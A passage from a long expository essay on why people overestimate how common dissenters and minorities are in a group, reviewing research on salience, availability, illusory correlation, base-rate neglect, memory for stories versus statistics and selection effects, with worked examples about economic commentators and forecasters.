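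Kardosh and Sklar accept that both mechanisms probably contribute. To illustrate, we can suppose that people see minority faces as if each were twice as visible as the other faces, then move their estimates towards 50%, giving what they saw a weight of 0.7. For the two larger shares, the measured column uses white participants' answers.

| True share | Doubled visibility only | Hedging only | Both | Measured |
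|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 62% | 46% | 59% | 59% |
| 25% | 40% | 32% | 43% | 43% |
| 5% | 10% | 11% | 17% | 15% |
| 3% | 6% | 8% | 12% | not measured |

The values 2 and 0.7 were chosen to match the first two rows, so only the 5% row is a test, and the prediction there is off by about two points. Still, the table shows why the two camps can reach different conclusions from similar errors. Near 50%, hedging has almost no effect, and extra visibility accounts for nearly all the error. At 5% or below, where most of the survey questions about small minorities fall, hedging alone raises the estimate more than doubled visibility does.

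The two sides also disagree about how much the errors matter. Kardosh and colleagues showed participants grids of faces from one college programme and a video about another that stated its share of Black students, which was 5% in both. Support for doing more to increase diversity averaged 71.1 out of 100 with the grids and 74.5 with the video. YouGov found that telling people the true sizes of groups changed their views on gun laws and on transgender people's access to bathrooms only very slightly. Correcting people's impression of how many dissenters there are might have equally little effect on what they think of the dissent.

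### A lone dissenter among experts

The two accounts lead to different predictions about the newspaper's table. If salience explains the attention, readers will look at the 9% forecast sooner and for longer than at the others, even if they know exactly how many forecasters there are. The effect should weaken as more forecasters join the dissenter, and vanish once half the forecasts are 9%. It should also depend on layout, because a reader can see a face or an odd number at a glance but has to read a column to learn that its author disagrees with the others. Salience should therefore matter more for forecasters in a table than for columnists on a page, unless the headlines make the disagreement obvious.

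Rescaling predicts that readers will overstate the share of dissenters when asked for a percentage, that the least certain readers will overstate it most, and that the error will shrink if they count. It predicts nothing about where readers look or whom they read. It should also apply to minorities that don't stand out. If three of the hundred forecasters expect a crash and a different three work in Leeds, readers should overestimate both shares about equally. If they overestimate the share of crash forecasters by more, something about the crash forecasts must have drawn extra attention. This experiment, with eye tracking, would test both accounts on a group of experts.

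Rescaling could explain all the error in people's percentage estimates without explaining why one dissenter gets half the attention. For example, an outsider can sensibly estimate how many economists are pessimistic and still spend a whole evening reading the most pessimistic one.

Research on distance gives a little support to the hedging account. Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to estimate the share of people of colour in their neighbourhood, city, state and country, and found that overestimation became more likely as the area grew. People see their neighbours directly but hardly see most of the country, so they are less certain about larger areas. But they also depend more on the media for information about those areas, so the selection effects described in the previous section could also explain the result.

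Of these findings, the closest to dissent by opinion concerns groups whose values seem threatening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Outnumbered*, Rebecca Ponce de Leon, Jacqueline Rifkin and Richard Larrick found that people exaggerate the presence of groups they see as ideologically different from themselves. An optimist would therefore notice a crash forecaster more readily than another pessimist would, even in the same table. But this finding is about groups that differ from the observer, whereas a standout differs from the rest of their own group.

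Observers also give more weight to unusual facts about a person. In *The Distinctiveness Effect in Social Categorization*, a set of three studies from 1995, participants predicted the preferences of someone who belonged to both a rare category and a common one, such as a sky diver who also played tennis. They associated the person more with sky diving than with tennis. Likewise, if a commentator writes one column about a coming crash and forty about tax and pensions, most readers may come to think of them as the one who predicted the crash.

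## How memory turns one vivid person into a frequency

A week after looking at the table of a hundred forecasts, the reader no longer has it and remembers only a few of the names. If a friend asks how many forecasters expect a crash, the reader has to answer from those few. In the visibility formula, p(x) is now the probability that the reader saw a forecaster and still remembers them.

The experiments in this section used lists of names, descriptions of invented people, coloured words and news headlines. None had participants judge a group of experts or columnists, although the lists of famous names come fairly close.

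### From a question to a number

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that when people can't count the cases, they often judge something to be common if examples come to mind easily. They may search their memory for examples or only sense how hard the search would be. A person might estimate the divorce rate in their town, for instance, by thinking of acquaintances who have divorced.

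The method often works, because people usually remember more examples of common things. They are also good at estimating how many examples they could recall. Tversky and Kahneman gave 28 people seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the average numbers people actually produced.

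People can misjudge how common something is when examples come to mind easily for reasons other than frequency. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but people can think of words much more easily by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful 2016 replication with about 2,900 participants.

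### The famous-names experiment

Tversky and Kahneman's eighth study comes closest to the case of judging a group by its best-known members. They recorded four lists of 39 names, read at one name every two seconds. Two lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. The other two had 19 very famous men, such as Richard Nixon, and 20 less famous women, so the more famous sex was always outnumbered by one.

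Some participants wrote down all the names they could remember. On average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Other participants judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of the 99 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

Participants recalled 65% of the famous names and 42% of the others, which makes the ratio in the formula 1.5. Famous people made up 49% of the list but 59% of the names recalled. This small distortion was enough to reverse the answer because the true numbers were nearly equal. The experiment doesn't show how far off people would have been if asked to estimate a percentage.

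Lewandowsky and Smith (1983), in *The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances*, asked participants to estimate percentages. They also repeated the obscure names to try to make them easier to remember. Participants knew to count each name only once in their estimates.

| How the list presented the obscure names | True share of famous names | Share among names recalled | Average estimate |
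|---|---|---|---|
| Once each | 57% | 85% | 64% |
| Three times each | 57% | 61% | 56% |
| Five times each | 50% | 52% | 47% |

As the obscure names became easier to recall, the estimates for the famous ones fell. Lewandowsky and Smith also tried showing the obscure names for longer and in flashing colours, which raised recall and lowered the estimates, though by much less. Because both ways of improving recall lowered the estimates, memory is more likely to be the cause. Telling participants beforehand that they would have to estimate the proportions made little difference. They said 63%, compared with 66% for those who didn't know.

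However, the estimates were much closer to the truth than the recalled names were. In the first row, participants who answered with the share among the names they recalled would have said 85%, not 64%. Perhaps they had a rough sense of the numbers that didn't depend on recalling anyone. They may also have hedged towards 50%, as people do when they estimate the size of minorities. In the hedging formula from the previous section, a weight of one third on the recalled share and a prior of 50% turns 85% into 64%. The same weight gives 54% and 51% for the other two rows, where participants estimated 56% and 47%.

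Recall influences judgements of frequency but doesn't fully determine them. Within most of Lewandowsky and Smith's conditions, people who recalled relatively more famous names did not reliably give higher estimates, and the correlation across all conditions was only 0.24. Lewandowsky and Smith also cite a 1977 experiment on the names of countries and kibbutzim, in which only some measures of how easily names came to mind predicted people's estimates, and then only some of the time.

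### Further out counts as more

Rothbart, Fulero, Jensen, Howard and Birrell (1978) tested a kind of vividness that is closer to holding an unusual opinion. They showed people information about the members of a group, such as their heights, and later asked how many were over six feet tall. The group had two versions with the same average height, and in both a fifth of the men were over six feet. In one version the tall men were only slightly over six feet, and in the other some were much taller. People who saw the very tall men estimated that more of the group was over six feet.

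The same thing happened with behaviour. When a fifth of the group had committed crimes, people who read about serious crimes estimated more criminals than people who read about petty ones. Rothbart and colleagues attributed this to availability, meaning that extreme individuals are easier to remember and so seem more numerous.

Two panels of a hundred forecasters could each have an average unemployment forecast of 5% and three members above 8%. On one panel the three all say 8.5%, and on the other they all say 15%. To keep the averages equal, the other 97 members of the second panel need to forecast only 0.2 percentage points lower on average than their counterparts on the first, which few readers would notice. If Rothbart and colleagues' result extends to forecasts, readers will remember the second panel as having more alarmists, although both have three.

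### How many examples come, or how easily

Tversky and Kahneman defined availability as the ease with which examples come to mind, but in the famous-names study they measured it by the number of names recalled. People who find examples easily usually recall more of them, but an experimenter can separate ease from number by making people produce so many examples that the task becomes difficult.

In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, then to rate how assertive they were. Those who described twelve had more evidence of being assertive, but they rated themselves lower. The researchers concluded that people had noticed how hard it was to find twelve examples and inferred that they couldn't be very assertive. On this account, how easily people recall examples affects their judgment more than how many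 they recall. Psychologists call this the *ease-of-retrieval effect*.

The ease-of-retrieval effect became one of the best-known findings in social psychology. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 582 results from 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect. In experiments modelled on the original, the feeling of ease accounted for only about a third to a half of it. One possible explanation for the rest is that people who have to find twelve examples also think of more counterexamples. Weingarten and Hutchinson also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successful experiments and leave out failures, and allowing for it reduced the effect by up to a third.

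Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) used the same data to argue that publication bias explains nearly all of the effect. If an effect is real, large and small studies should find roughly the same size on average. If journals print only significant results, published effects will shrink as samples grow, because a small study needs a large effect to reach significance. These studies show that pattern. The original correction had given studies of every size equal weight. It included several results from fewer than ten people each, most of them from a single study of 198 children that had been split into pieces. When Replication Index gave larger studies more weight, the estimated effect was close to zero.

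This argument depends on a statistical model of studies that nobody can see, but there is also more direct evidence. According to Replication Index, a project repeated 12 experiments on a large national sample and replicated all but the assertiveness experiment, which had 1,323 participants. A preregistered replication in 2021 also failed.

More recent experiments have also failed to find the effect. Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025), in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, showed people brand logos paired with pleasant and unpleasant words, then asked them to recall a few or many of those words and to rate the brand. Across two preregistered experiments with 392 people, recalling more words felt harder, but the difficulty had no detectable effect on the ratings. People who said that remembering was easy did show stronger effects of the pairings, but that could be because they had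 learned the pairings better.

Tamayo, Ayala and Olivera-La Rosa (2026), in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments*, tested a situation closer to a newspaper reader's. Participants wrote either two or six reasons why a headline might be true, or why it might be false, and then rated its credibility. Six reasons felt harder to write than two, but the number made no reliable difference to credibility in either of two experiments (128 and 135 people). The content of the reasons did matter. In the first experiment, people who had argued for the headlines rated them 4.92 out of 9, and those who had argued against rated them 3.65. Tamayo and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test. Even two reasons were fairly hard to write, with a median difficulty of 6.83 out of 9, so neither group experienced the ease that the theory requires.

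The effect may still hold for judgements about memory. In *The Role of Ease of Retrieval and Attribution in Memory Judgments*, people asked to recall twelve childhood events were more likely than those asked to recall four to conclude that they had forgotten much of their childhood. Replication Index notes strong results from another set of experiments on memory judgements. This exception makes sense because difficulty in remembering is direct evidence of a poor memory but only indirect evidence of being unassertive.

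Most of these experiments asked people to rate themselves, a brand or a headline, so they don't show whether ease affects estimates of how many members of a group hold a view. The famous-names results could arise without any feeling of ease, just because people recall more famous names than obscure ones and base their answer partly on those names.

### Rare people doing rare things

When people compare groups from memory, such as two magazines or two professions, they can perceive an *illusory correlation*, a link between two things that are unrelated in the information they saw, or less closely related than they think. Tversky and Kahneman discuss early experiments on this by Loren and Jean Chapman. In one, people saw pairs of words equally often but thought that related pairs, such as bacon and eggs, had come up more often. In another, people looked at patients' drawings alongside their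 symptoms and greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients drew peculiar eyes. The belief persisted even when the real correlation was negative.

David Hamilton and Robert Gifford extended the idea to social groups in 1976. Participants read descriptions of people from a larger group A and a smaller group B. Good behaviour was more common than bad, and the ratio was the same in both groups. Yet participants overestimated how much of the bad behaviour came from group B, and they liked that group less.

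Hamilton and Gifford's explanation is called *shared distinctiveness*. Members of B and bad behaviour were both rare, so a member of B behaving badly was doubly unusual. People would therefore remember those cases best, and the availability heuristic would make them seem more frequent. If that were right, a dissenter at a small magazine would be doubly memorable.

Weigl, Pham and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of shared distinctiveness on source memory*, tested whether memory works this way. Forty students studied lists of positive and negative words, two-thirds in one colour and a third in another. A third of the words in each colour were negative. Afterwards, the students estimated that 39% of the words in the common colour had been negative, and 46% of those in the rare colour. This was the expected illusory correlation, though it was modest.

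The memory results fit the explanation less well. Overall, students remembered the colour of words no better when it was the rare colour than when it was the common one. They did somewhat better with negative words than positive words in the rare colour, but somewhat better with positive words in the common colour, which shared distinctiveness doesn't predict. How well a student remembered the words also did not predict how strong their illusion was. Weigl and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in the students' brains and found a stronger response to the rare colour, of a kind researchers associate with attention. But being both rare and negative did not make words more likely to be remembered.

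The study had only forty participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship between memory and the illusion. Several earlier studies, including some by the same researchers, had found one. Weigl and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed. Experiments in which people freely recall what they saw tend to support shared distinctiveness, while several that use statistical models to separate memory from guessing do not.

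Guessing could produce some of the bias. According to *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?*, people who remember an item but not its source tend to guess the source based on their general expectations and the proportions they have experienced. A reader who remembers an alarming article but not where it appeared may therefore attribute it to a magazine they already associate with alarm, and count it as another example of that magazine's alarmism.

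Another explanation doesn't require vivid memories. People see fewer members of the smaller group, so they are less sure about it and may hedge more. The true share of negative words was 33%. With a prior of 50%, the hedging formula gives the students' estimate of 39% for the common colour if the weight on what they saw is 0.65, and their estimate of 46% for the rare colour if the weight is 0.23. We chose these weights to match the estimates, so they don't test the explanation, but they show that unequal uncertainty is enough to produce the illusion. Weigl and colleagues prefer a different account, in which people first learn that the larger group is mostly positive and then attend to whatever distinguishes the smaller one. They call this interpretation preliminary and note that models without this shift in attention have fitted other experiments equally well.

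### Counting the writers at a magazine

Suppose four of a magazine's 40 regular writers hold unusual views, and someone asks a reader how many do. The reader has no list of the writers. The table below shows how the reader would answer if different results from this section and the last one carried over to magazines.

| How the reader reaches an answer | Share with unusual views | Number out of 40 |
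|---|---|---|
| Counts everyone correctly | 10% | 4 |
| Errs as much as Lewandowsky and Smith's participants did in their estimates | 13% | 5 |
| Uses the share among writers recalled, with Tversky and Kahneman's recall rates | 15% | 6 |
| Knows the true share but hedges towards 50%, with a weight of 0.7 on the truth | 18% | 7 |
| Uses the share among writers recalled, with Lewandowsky and Smith's recall rates | 39% | 16 |

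Lewandowsky and Smith's participants multiplied the odds of a famous name by about 1.3, and the second row applies the same factor to the dissenters. For the last row, we assume that the reader recalls 40% of the writers with unusual views and 7% of the others, as participants did with famous names and names from a telephone directory. The reader would then have about four writers in mind, one or two of them dissenters, and would answer 16 by assuming that the rest of the magazine was similar. The experiments suggest that people seldom rely on recall so completely, so an answer between five and ten seems more likely than 16. All the rows also depend on the assumption that unusual views help memory about as much as fame does, which nobody has measured for columnists.

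The reader's estimate probably also depends on details that don't change the true number of dissenters. If the four dissenters want to abolish money rather than cut a tax, Rothbart and colleagues' results suggest that the estimate will rise. If the orthodox writers appear every week and the dissenters twice a year, it should fall, because repetition made obscure names easier to recall in Lewandowsky and Smith's experiments. Conversely, if one dissenter writes every week, the reader may remember the magazine as full of dissenters.

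To tell the two versions of availability apart, an experimenter could ask some readers to name one writer with unusual views and others to name four, then ask everyone for an estimate. The readers asked for four names should give lower estimates if the feeling of ease drives the answer, because their search was harder, and higher estimates if the number of examples in mind drives it.

Memory may also affect how important a person seems. In *Memory accessibility as a cue for perceived importance*, people tended to judge information they remembered as more important than information they had forgotten. A reader who can name only one of the magazine's 40 writers might therefore think that writer matters most, even if the reader correctly believes that hardly any of the others agree with that writer.

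## Judging a group by one member

The outsider who remembered one gloomy commentator concluded that the whole profession was gloomy. Conversely, someone who thinks a profession is gloomy may assume that a member they meet is gloomy too. Both inferences require weighing what we know about one person against what we know about the group.

Participants in this section's experiments judged students, engineers, welfare recipients, taxis and product reviews. None judged columnists or forecasters, so applying the results to commentators is extrapolation.

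### How much one member should count

Generalising from one person can be reasonable. Suppose the outsider knows nothing about economic commentators, so any share of crash forecasters from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. The outsider then meets one commentator, picked at random, who predicts a crash. By Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next one will also predict a crash is (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of commentators met so far and s is the number who predicted a crash. Meeting this one commentator therefore raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3.

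A second outsider has already read 30 randomly chosen commentators, none of whom expected a crash. Reading the same gloomy commentator raises this outsider's estimate from 1/32 to 2/33, or from about 3% to 6%. That is a rise of 3 percentage points, compared with 17 for the newcomer.

The rule holds only if the commentator was picked at random. If the outsider learns that this commentator is very unusual for the profession, the meeting should hardly change their view of the others.

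### The welfare recipient and the prison guard

Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett tested in 1980 whether people make that allowance. Participants in their first study read a vivid story about a woman on welfare, whom Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes* describes as abusing the system. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, the researchers told some participants that she was typical of people on welfare, others that she was atypical, and a control group nothing about how typical she was. The story made participants' attitudes to welfare less positive, whether the researchers had called her typical or atypical. A second study used a prison guard instead, and again the label made little difference to what people thought of the whole group.

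Someone who believed that the woman was atypical had no reason to think worse of recipients in general, since most were not like her. But the participants may not have believed the label. Even those who did might reasonably have thought less of the welfare system without thinking that abuse was common, because a single case shows that the rules allow it.

An experiment with commentators could avoid the second problem by asking readers for a number. Readers would see a dissenter's column with a note saying that the writer's views are typical, a note saying that they are very unusual, or no note. They would then estimate how many of the hundred commentators expect a crash. People tend to hedge when they estimate percentages, but they should hedge about equally in all three conditions, so any difference between conditions would come from the notes. If the 1980 result carries over, the column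 will still raise readers' estimates even when the newspaper calls the writer a lone voice.

### Guessing someone's profession

The best-known experiments on reasoning from a group to a person are in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They proposed that people judge how likely someone is to belong to a category by how closely that person resembles its typical member. Psychologists call this the *representativeness heuristic*.

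In one study, participants read a sketch of a graduate student called Tom W., who was intelligent, tidy, fond of corny puns and not much interested in other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. A second group, of 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The two groups' average rankings correlated at 0.97. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, even though a third group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students.

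The psychology students didn't trust the sketch. Kahneman and Tversky had told them it came from projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous images, and the students expected predictions from such tests to be right only 23% of the time. In a follow-up with different sketches, the researchers told one group that people usually got 55% of these predictions right, and told another group 27%. The second group was less confident in its first choices, giving them a 56% chance of being correct, compared with 70% in the first group. But its rankings were no closer to the base rates, although they should have been if the sketches were less reliable. As with the "atypical" label, people accepted that the evidence was weak but still used it in much the same way.

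The lawyers and engineers experiment tested more directly whether people use the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that the descriptions were of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful 45-year-old with no interest in politics, who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

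Suppose Jack's description fits four times as large a share of engineers as of lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that he is an engineer are then 30/70 × 4 for the first group, a probability of 63%, and 70/30 × 4 for the second, a probability of 90%. We can't know that the likelihood ratio is four, but whatever it is, the second group's odds should be 5.44 times the first group's, since (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44.

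Participants' answers across the five descriptions averaged 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. If 50% were the right answer for a description in the first group, the right answer for the same description in the second group would be 84%.

Participants did know how to use the base rate. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man chosen at random, without describing him, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. The researchers also wrote a deliberately uninformative description of a man called Dick, who was 30, married, able and well liked by his colleagues. Both groups gave a median answer of 50% for Dick. They may have assumed that an experimenter wouldn't include a description unless it was useful.

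The same error could make a reader too sure that a particular commentator is a dissenter. In the first section's example, the chance that a dissenter had written the column with the alarming headline was only 23%. A reader who judged only by resemblance, as if dissenters were as common as orthodox commentators, would put it at about 90%.

### When people do use base rates

Critics of this research argue that the results depend heavily on the task. In the engineers experiment, participants read the base rate in the instructions. Don, Worthy and Livesey (2021), in *Hearing hooves, thinking zebras*, cite several studies in which people's decisions followed the base rate more closely when they had learned it from one case after another, and a 1996 review by Jonathan Koehler of how the use of base rates varies with the task. On this evidence, a single gloomy column should be less likely to mislead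 someone who has read economic commentary for years than someone who has only seen the figure of 3% in a survey. But long-time newspaper readers learn how often dissenters appear in newspapers, which may be much more than 3% of the time.

Experience doesn't always help, either. Don and colleagues review the *inverse base-rate effect*, which Douglas Medin and Stephen Edelson reported in 1988. Participants play a doctor and learn from a series of patients that those with a headache and nausea have one disease, while those with a headache and a fever have another that is a third as common. Then they see a patient with nausea and a fever. Each symptom is equally good evidence for its disease, so the common disease is the better guess, but most people choose the rare one.

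According to one family of theories, this happens because attention shifts to whatever distinguishes the rare disease, as in Weigl and colleagues' account of illusory correlation. A simple preference for novelty can't explain it, because people tend to choose the common disease when a patient has only a headache. Suppose orthodox commentators write about debt and jobs, while dissenters write about debt and gold. If the effect extends to commentators, readers will assume that a new writer who mentions both jobs and gold is a dissenter.

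Base-rate neglect also still appears when researchers account for other biases that could be mistaken for it. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) asked lab participants to guess the percentage of red balls in an urn from a few draws, then to revise their guess after more draws. In a simple model of the answers, participants both neglected their earlier beliefs and overreacted to new evidence. When the model included other biases, such as favouring evidence that confirms existing beliefs, only the neglect remained for participants as a whole. Individuals varied a lot, and more of them read too much into a run of identical draws than neglected their earlier beliefs.

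The other main objections are easiest to explain with a standard problem about taxis. In the version in *How People Use Statistics* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2025), 25% of a city's taxis are Green and 75% are Blue. A taxi is involved in a hit-and-run, and a witness says it was Green. Tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The correct probability that the taxi was Green is 57%.

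Maya Bar-Hillel argued in 1980 that people ignore a base rate when it seems irrelevant to the case, and that giving it a causal meaning can make it seem relevant. If readers of the problem learned that Blue taxis cause 75% of the city's accidents, they might picture careless Blue drivers and give the figure more weight, although the arithmetic would be the same. By the same reasoning, readers might give the 3% figure more weight if they knew why so few commentators expect a crash.

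Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that more people solve such problems when the numbers are given as counts of cases, called *natural frequencies*. Of 100 taxis, 25 are Green, and the witness would call 20 of these Green. The other 75 are Blue, and the witness would mistakenly call 15 of these Green. So the witness would call 35 taxis Green, and 20 of them, or 57%, really are Green.

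Bordalo and colleagues agree that this format helps but call it "no panacea". When their question named only one of the two possibilities, many people only multiplied its base rate by its likelihood. In the taxi problem this would give 25% × 80% = 20%, which leaves out the 15 Blue taxis.

### One feature at a time

Bordalo and colleagues also ran an experiment in April 2023 that casts doubt on the idea that people simply give base rates too little weight. They gave some online participants the taxi problem and others a problem about coloured balls with the same numbers. In the ball problem, a computer has a 25% chance of picking urn A and a 75% chance of picking urn B. Green balls make up 80% of urn A and 20% of urn B. The computer picks an urn and draws a green ball from it, and participants give the probability that the ball came from urn A. The correct answer is again 57%.

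In the urn problem, answers clustered at 25%, 50% and 80%. In the taxi problem, far more people answered about 80%, and the cluster at 50% almost disappeared. Many people therefore gave either the base rate or the witness's accuracy, and few combined the two. When the same participants did both problems, many switched from giving the base rate in the urn problem to giving the witness's accuracy in the taxi problem. A fixed tendency to underweight the base rate can't explain this switch, because both problems used the same numbers.

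Averages hide this pattern. The mean answer to the urn problem was 52%, which looks like a slightly cautious version of 57%. But if half of a group answered 25% and the other half 80%, the mean would be 52.5% and nobody would be close to it. The engineers experiment may have a similar explanation. If one participant in eight had answered with the base rate and the rest had ignored it, the two groups' averages would have differed by an eighth of the 40-point gap between the base rates. That is 5 points, the difference Kahneman and Tversky found.

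Bordalo and colleagues explain the clusters by attention. On their account, people attend to one salient feature of a problem and use only the number attached to it. A feature draws attention through *contrast*, when it strongly favours one answer over another, or through *prominence*, when the wording emphasises it. To test this, they raised the likelihood and found that more people attended to the signal and neglected the base rate. They also reworded the urn problem to emphasise the match between the ball and the urn, as the taxi problem does with the witness's report and the taxi. This accounted for almost all of the difference between the two problems.

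In the case of the hundred commentators, the salient feature is a person. Suppose readers see a survey in which 3 of the 100 expect a crash, along with a profile of one of the three, and then estimate how likely the next commentator they read is to expect a crash. If they attend to one feature at a time, some will answer 3% and others will give a high figure based on the person in the profile, with few answers in between. If the hedging account from the previous sections is right, most readers will give moderately inflated answers, perhaps between 6% and 25%. The average could easily be the same in both cases, so an experimenter would have to look at the individual answers.

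Layout should matter here, as it does in a table of forecasts, and more extreme dissenters should lead more readers to neglect the survey because the contrast is sharper. The attention account could also explain the 1980 result about the welfare recipient. Participants thinking about the woman had in mind a feature that strongly favoured one view of welfare, and the word "atypical" may not have stood out enough to compete with it.

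People may also focus on one type of member when they think about a group in general. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2015) models a person assessing a group as recalling only its most distinctive types, those that set it apart from other groups. Suppose 3% of economic commentators expect a crash, compared with 0.5% of academic economists. Expecting a crash is six times as common among the commentators, while the orthodox view is slightly less common among them. The distinctive type of commentator is then a crash forecaster, even though 97% of commentators don't expect a crash.

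If the shares were 60% and 10%, the ratio would still be six, but the stereotype would be right about most commentators. The model therefore predicts that stereotypes are least accurate when groups are similar. It also predicts that people overreact to information that fits a stereotype and underreact to information that contradicts it.

### A day later

Readers who see both the survey and the profile will probably remember the profile better. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) found that the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73% in one day, while the effect of a story faded by 32%.

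In an experiment described in a working paper by Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), participants estimated how likely it was that a randomly selected review of an imaginary product was positive. For one product they saw a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another they saw a story, which was a single randomly selected review with a few sentences about the customer's experience. One story was about Justin, who had stale fish and a rude waiter at a sushi restaurant. For a third product they had no extra information. They gave their estimates immediately and again a day later. Nobody received new information in between, so any change came from memory.

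Graeber and colleagues report that statistics had a larger effect than stories at first, so participants did not simply dismiss them. But after a day, a statistic kept 27% of its effect, compared with 68% for a story. A statistic therefore has to start about two and a half times as strong as a story to have the same effect the next day.

Suppose the survey lowers a reader's estimate of how many commentators expect a crash by 20 percentage points, and the profile raises it by 10. The estimate is then 10 points lower on the first day. At the rates above, the survey's effect shrinks to 5.4 points by the next day and the profile's to 6.8, which leaves the estimate 1.4 points higher than before the reader saw either. This assumes that the two effects add up, and that people forget what they read about commentators as quickly as they forget product reviews.

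Most of the gap came from people forgetting the information entirely. In the working paper, participants failed to recall it correctly in 73% of cases with statistics and 39% of cases with stories. When they remembered what kind of information they had seen and whether it was positive or negative, the effects of statistics and stories lasted about equally well. Graeber and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between similar memories. Sets of review statistics are much alike, but the story about Justin and his sushi has distinctive details. The gap widened as the number of products rose from one to three and then to six, and the effects of stories faded faster when the stories resembled each other.

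Orthodox columns also resemble each other. If interference works the same way for columnists, a reader will mix up the 97 and remember the dissenter's column separately. In another of the working paper's experiments, participants who had to imagine a typical review while reading a statistic remembered the statistic better the next day, although the statistic had changed their initial estimates no more than usual.

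## Why people do not allow for what they were not shown

An outsider who remembers only the dissenter could still judge the group fairly by correcting for how they came to hear of that one writer. The size of the correction depends on how they heard, and it can be very large.

Suppose dissenters make up 5% of the contributors to magazine A and 30% of the contributors to magazine B. A friend who subscribes to one of the two hands the outsider a photocopied article by a dissenter. The outsider had thought the friend equally likely to subscribe to either. If the friend picked the article at random, the odds are now 6 to 1 that the magazine is B, a probability of 86%.

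But the friend may have gone looking for a dissenter. If each of A's 100 contributors has a 5% chance of being one, the friend finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. For B the probability is almost exactly 100%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.006, and the article tells the outsider almost nothing. Shorter searches fall in between:

| Contributors the friend looked through | Chance of finding a dissenter in A | Chance in B | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the magazine is B |
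|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 6 | 86% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% | 3.7 | 79% |
| 20 | 64% | 99.9% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 100 | 99.4% | almost 100% | 1.006 | 50.1% |

The outsider holds the same article in every row, and nothing in it reveals how long the friend searched.

An unsuccessful search would be far more informative. If the friend looked through 20 contributors and found no dissenter, the odds would be about 450 to 1 in favour of A. But people rarely report failing to find a striking example.

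The number of articles also helps if the outsider knows how many contributors the friend checked. If the friend checked 100 and handed over every dissenting article, ten or more articles would be about 35 times as probable from B as from A. If the friend had checked up to 10,000 and stopped at ten articles, the number would not help the outsider distinguish A from B.

### A million true examples

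Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes this argument in his Slate Star Codex essay *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015). The essay opens with many news stories about cardiologists who performed needless surgery, harassed colleagues or hired a hitman. Alexander then admits that he has no reason to think cardiologists are worse than anyone else. He picked the profession more or less at random, after a cardiologist shouted at him.

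The second half of the title comes from the "Chinese robber fallacy", Alyssa Vance's name for attacking one group over a problem that is just as common in other groups. Alexander first took this for ordinary stereotyping, which people already know to avoid because one example proves little. He changed his mind when he thought about the numbers. If one in a thousand of more than a billion Chinese people is a robber, an accuser can produce a million true examples. Reciting one every ten seconds for twelve hours a day would take nearly eight months (Alexander says four), and the stereotype could still be false.

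Collecting more examples does not correct the error if the group is large enough to supply them. Readers also need to know the size of the group. Alexander imagines hearing one terrible story of police brutality a week, and assumes that the press misses fifty cases for each one it covers. That makes about 2,650 cases a year. If the United States has 100,000 police officers, there is one case for every 38 officers. If it has 500,000, there is one for every 190, and if it has ten million, one for every 3,800. Alexander leaves out the real number so that readers will notice that they had an opinion about the problem without knowing how many officers there are.

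Alexander didn't measure how many readers were misled by his cardiologist example. Economists and psychologists have run controlled experiments on the same mistake, using numbers, company founders, investment funds and business projects. None of the participants judged commentators or forecasters, so applying the results to those groups is an extrapolation.

### Averaging the numbers on the screen

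In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) told participants how the numbers they saw were selected. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants at the University of Bonn earned money for estimating their average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, adding others at random if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

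In one task the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 90 and 50. Participants saw a 150, guessed high, and then saw 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. But anyone who understood the rule knew that the two missing numbers were below 100, so each was 50, 70 or 90, an average of 70. Counting both as 70 lowers the estimate to 110, the true answer.

A control group had the same information, but the computer showed them two 70s in place of the missing numbers. Their median answer was 110. Participants who had to supply the missing numbers themselves gave a median answer of 120 and a mean of 119.

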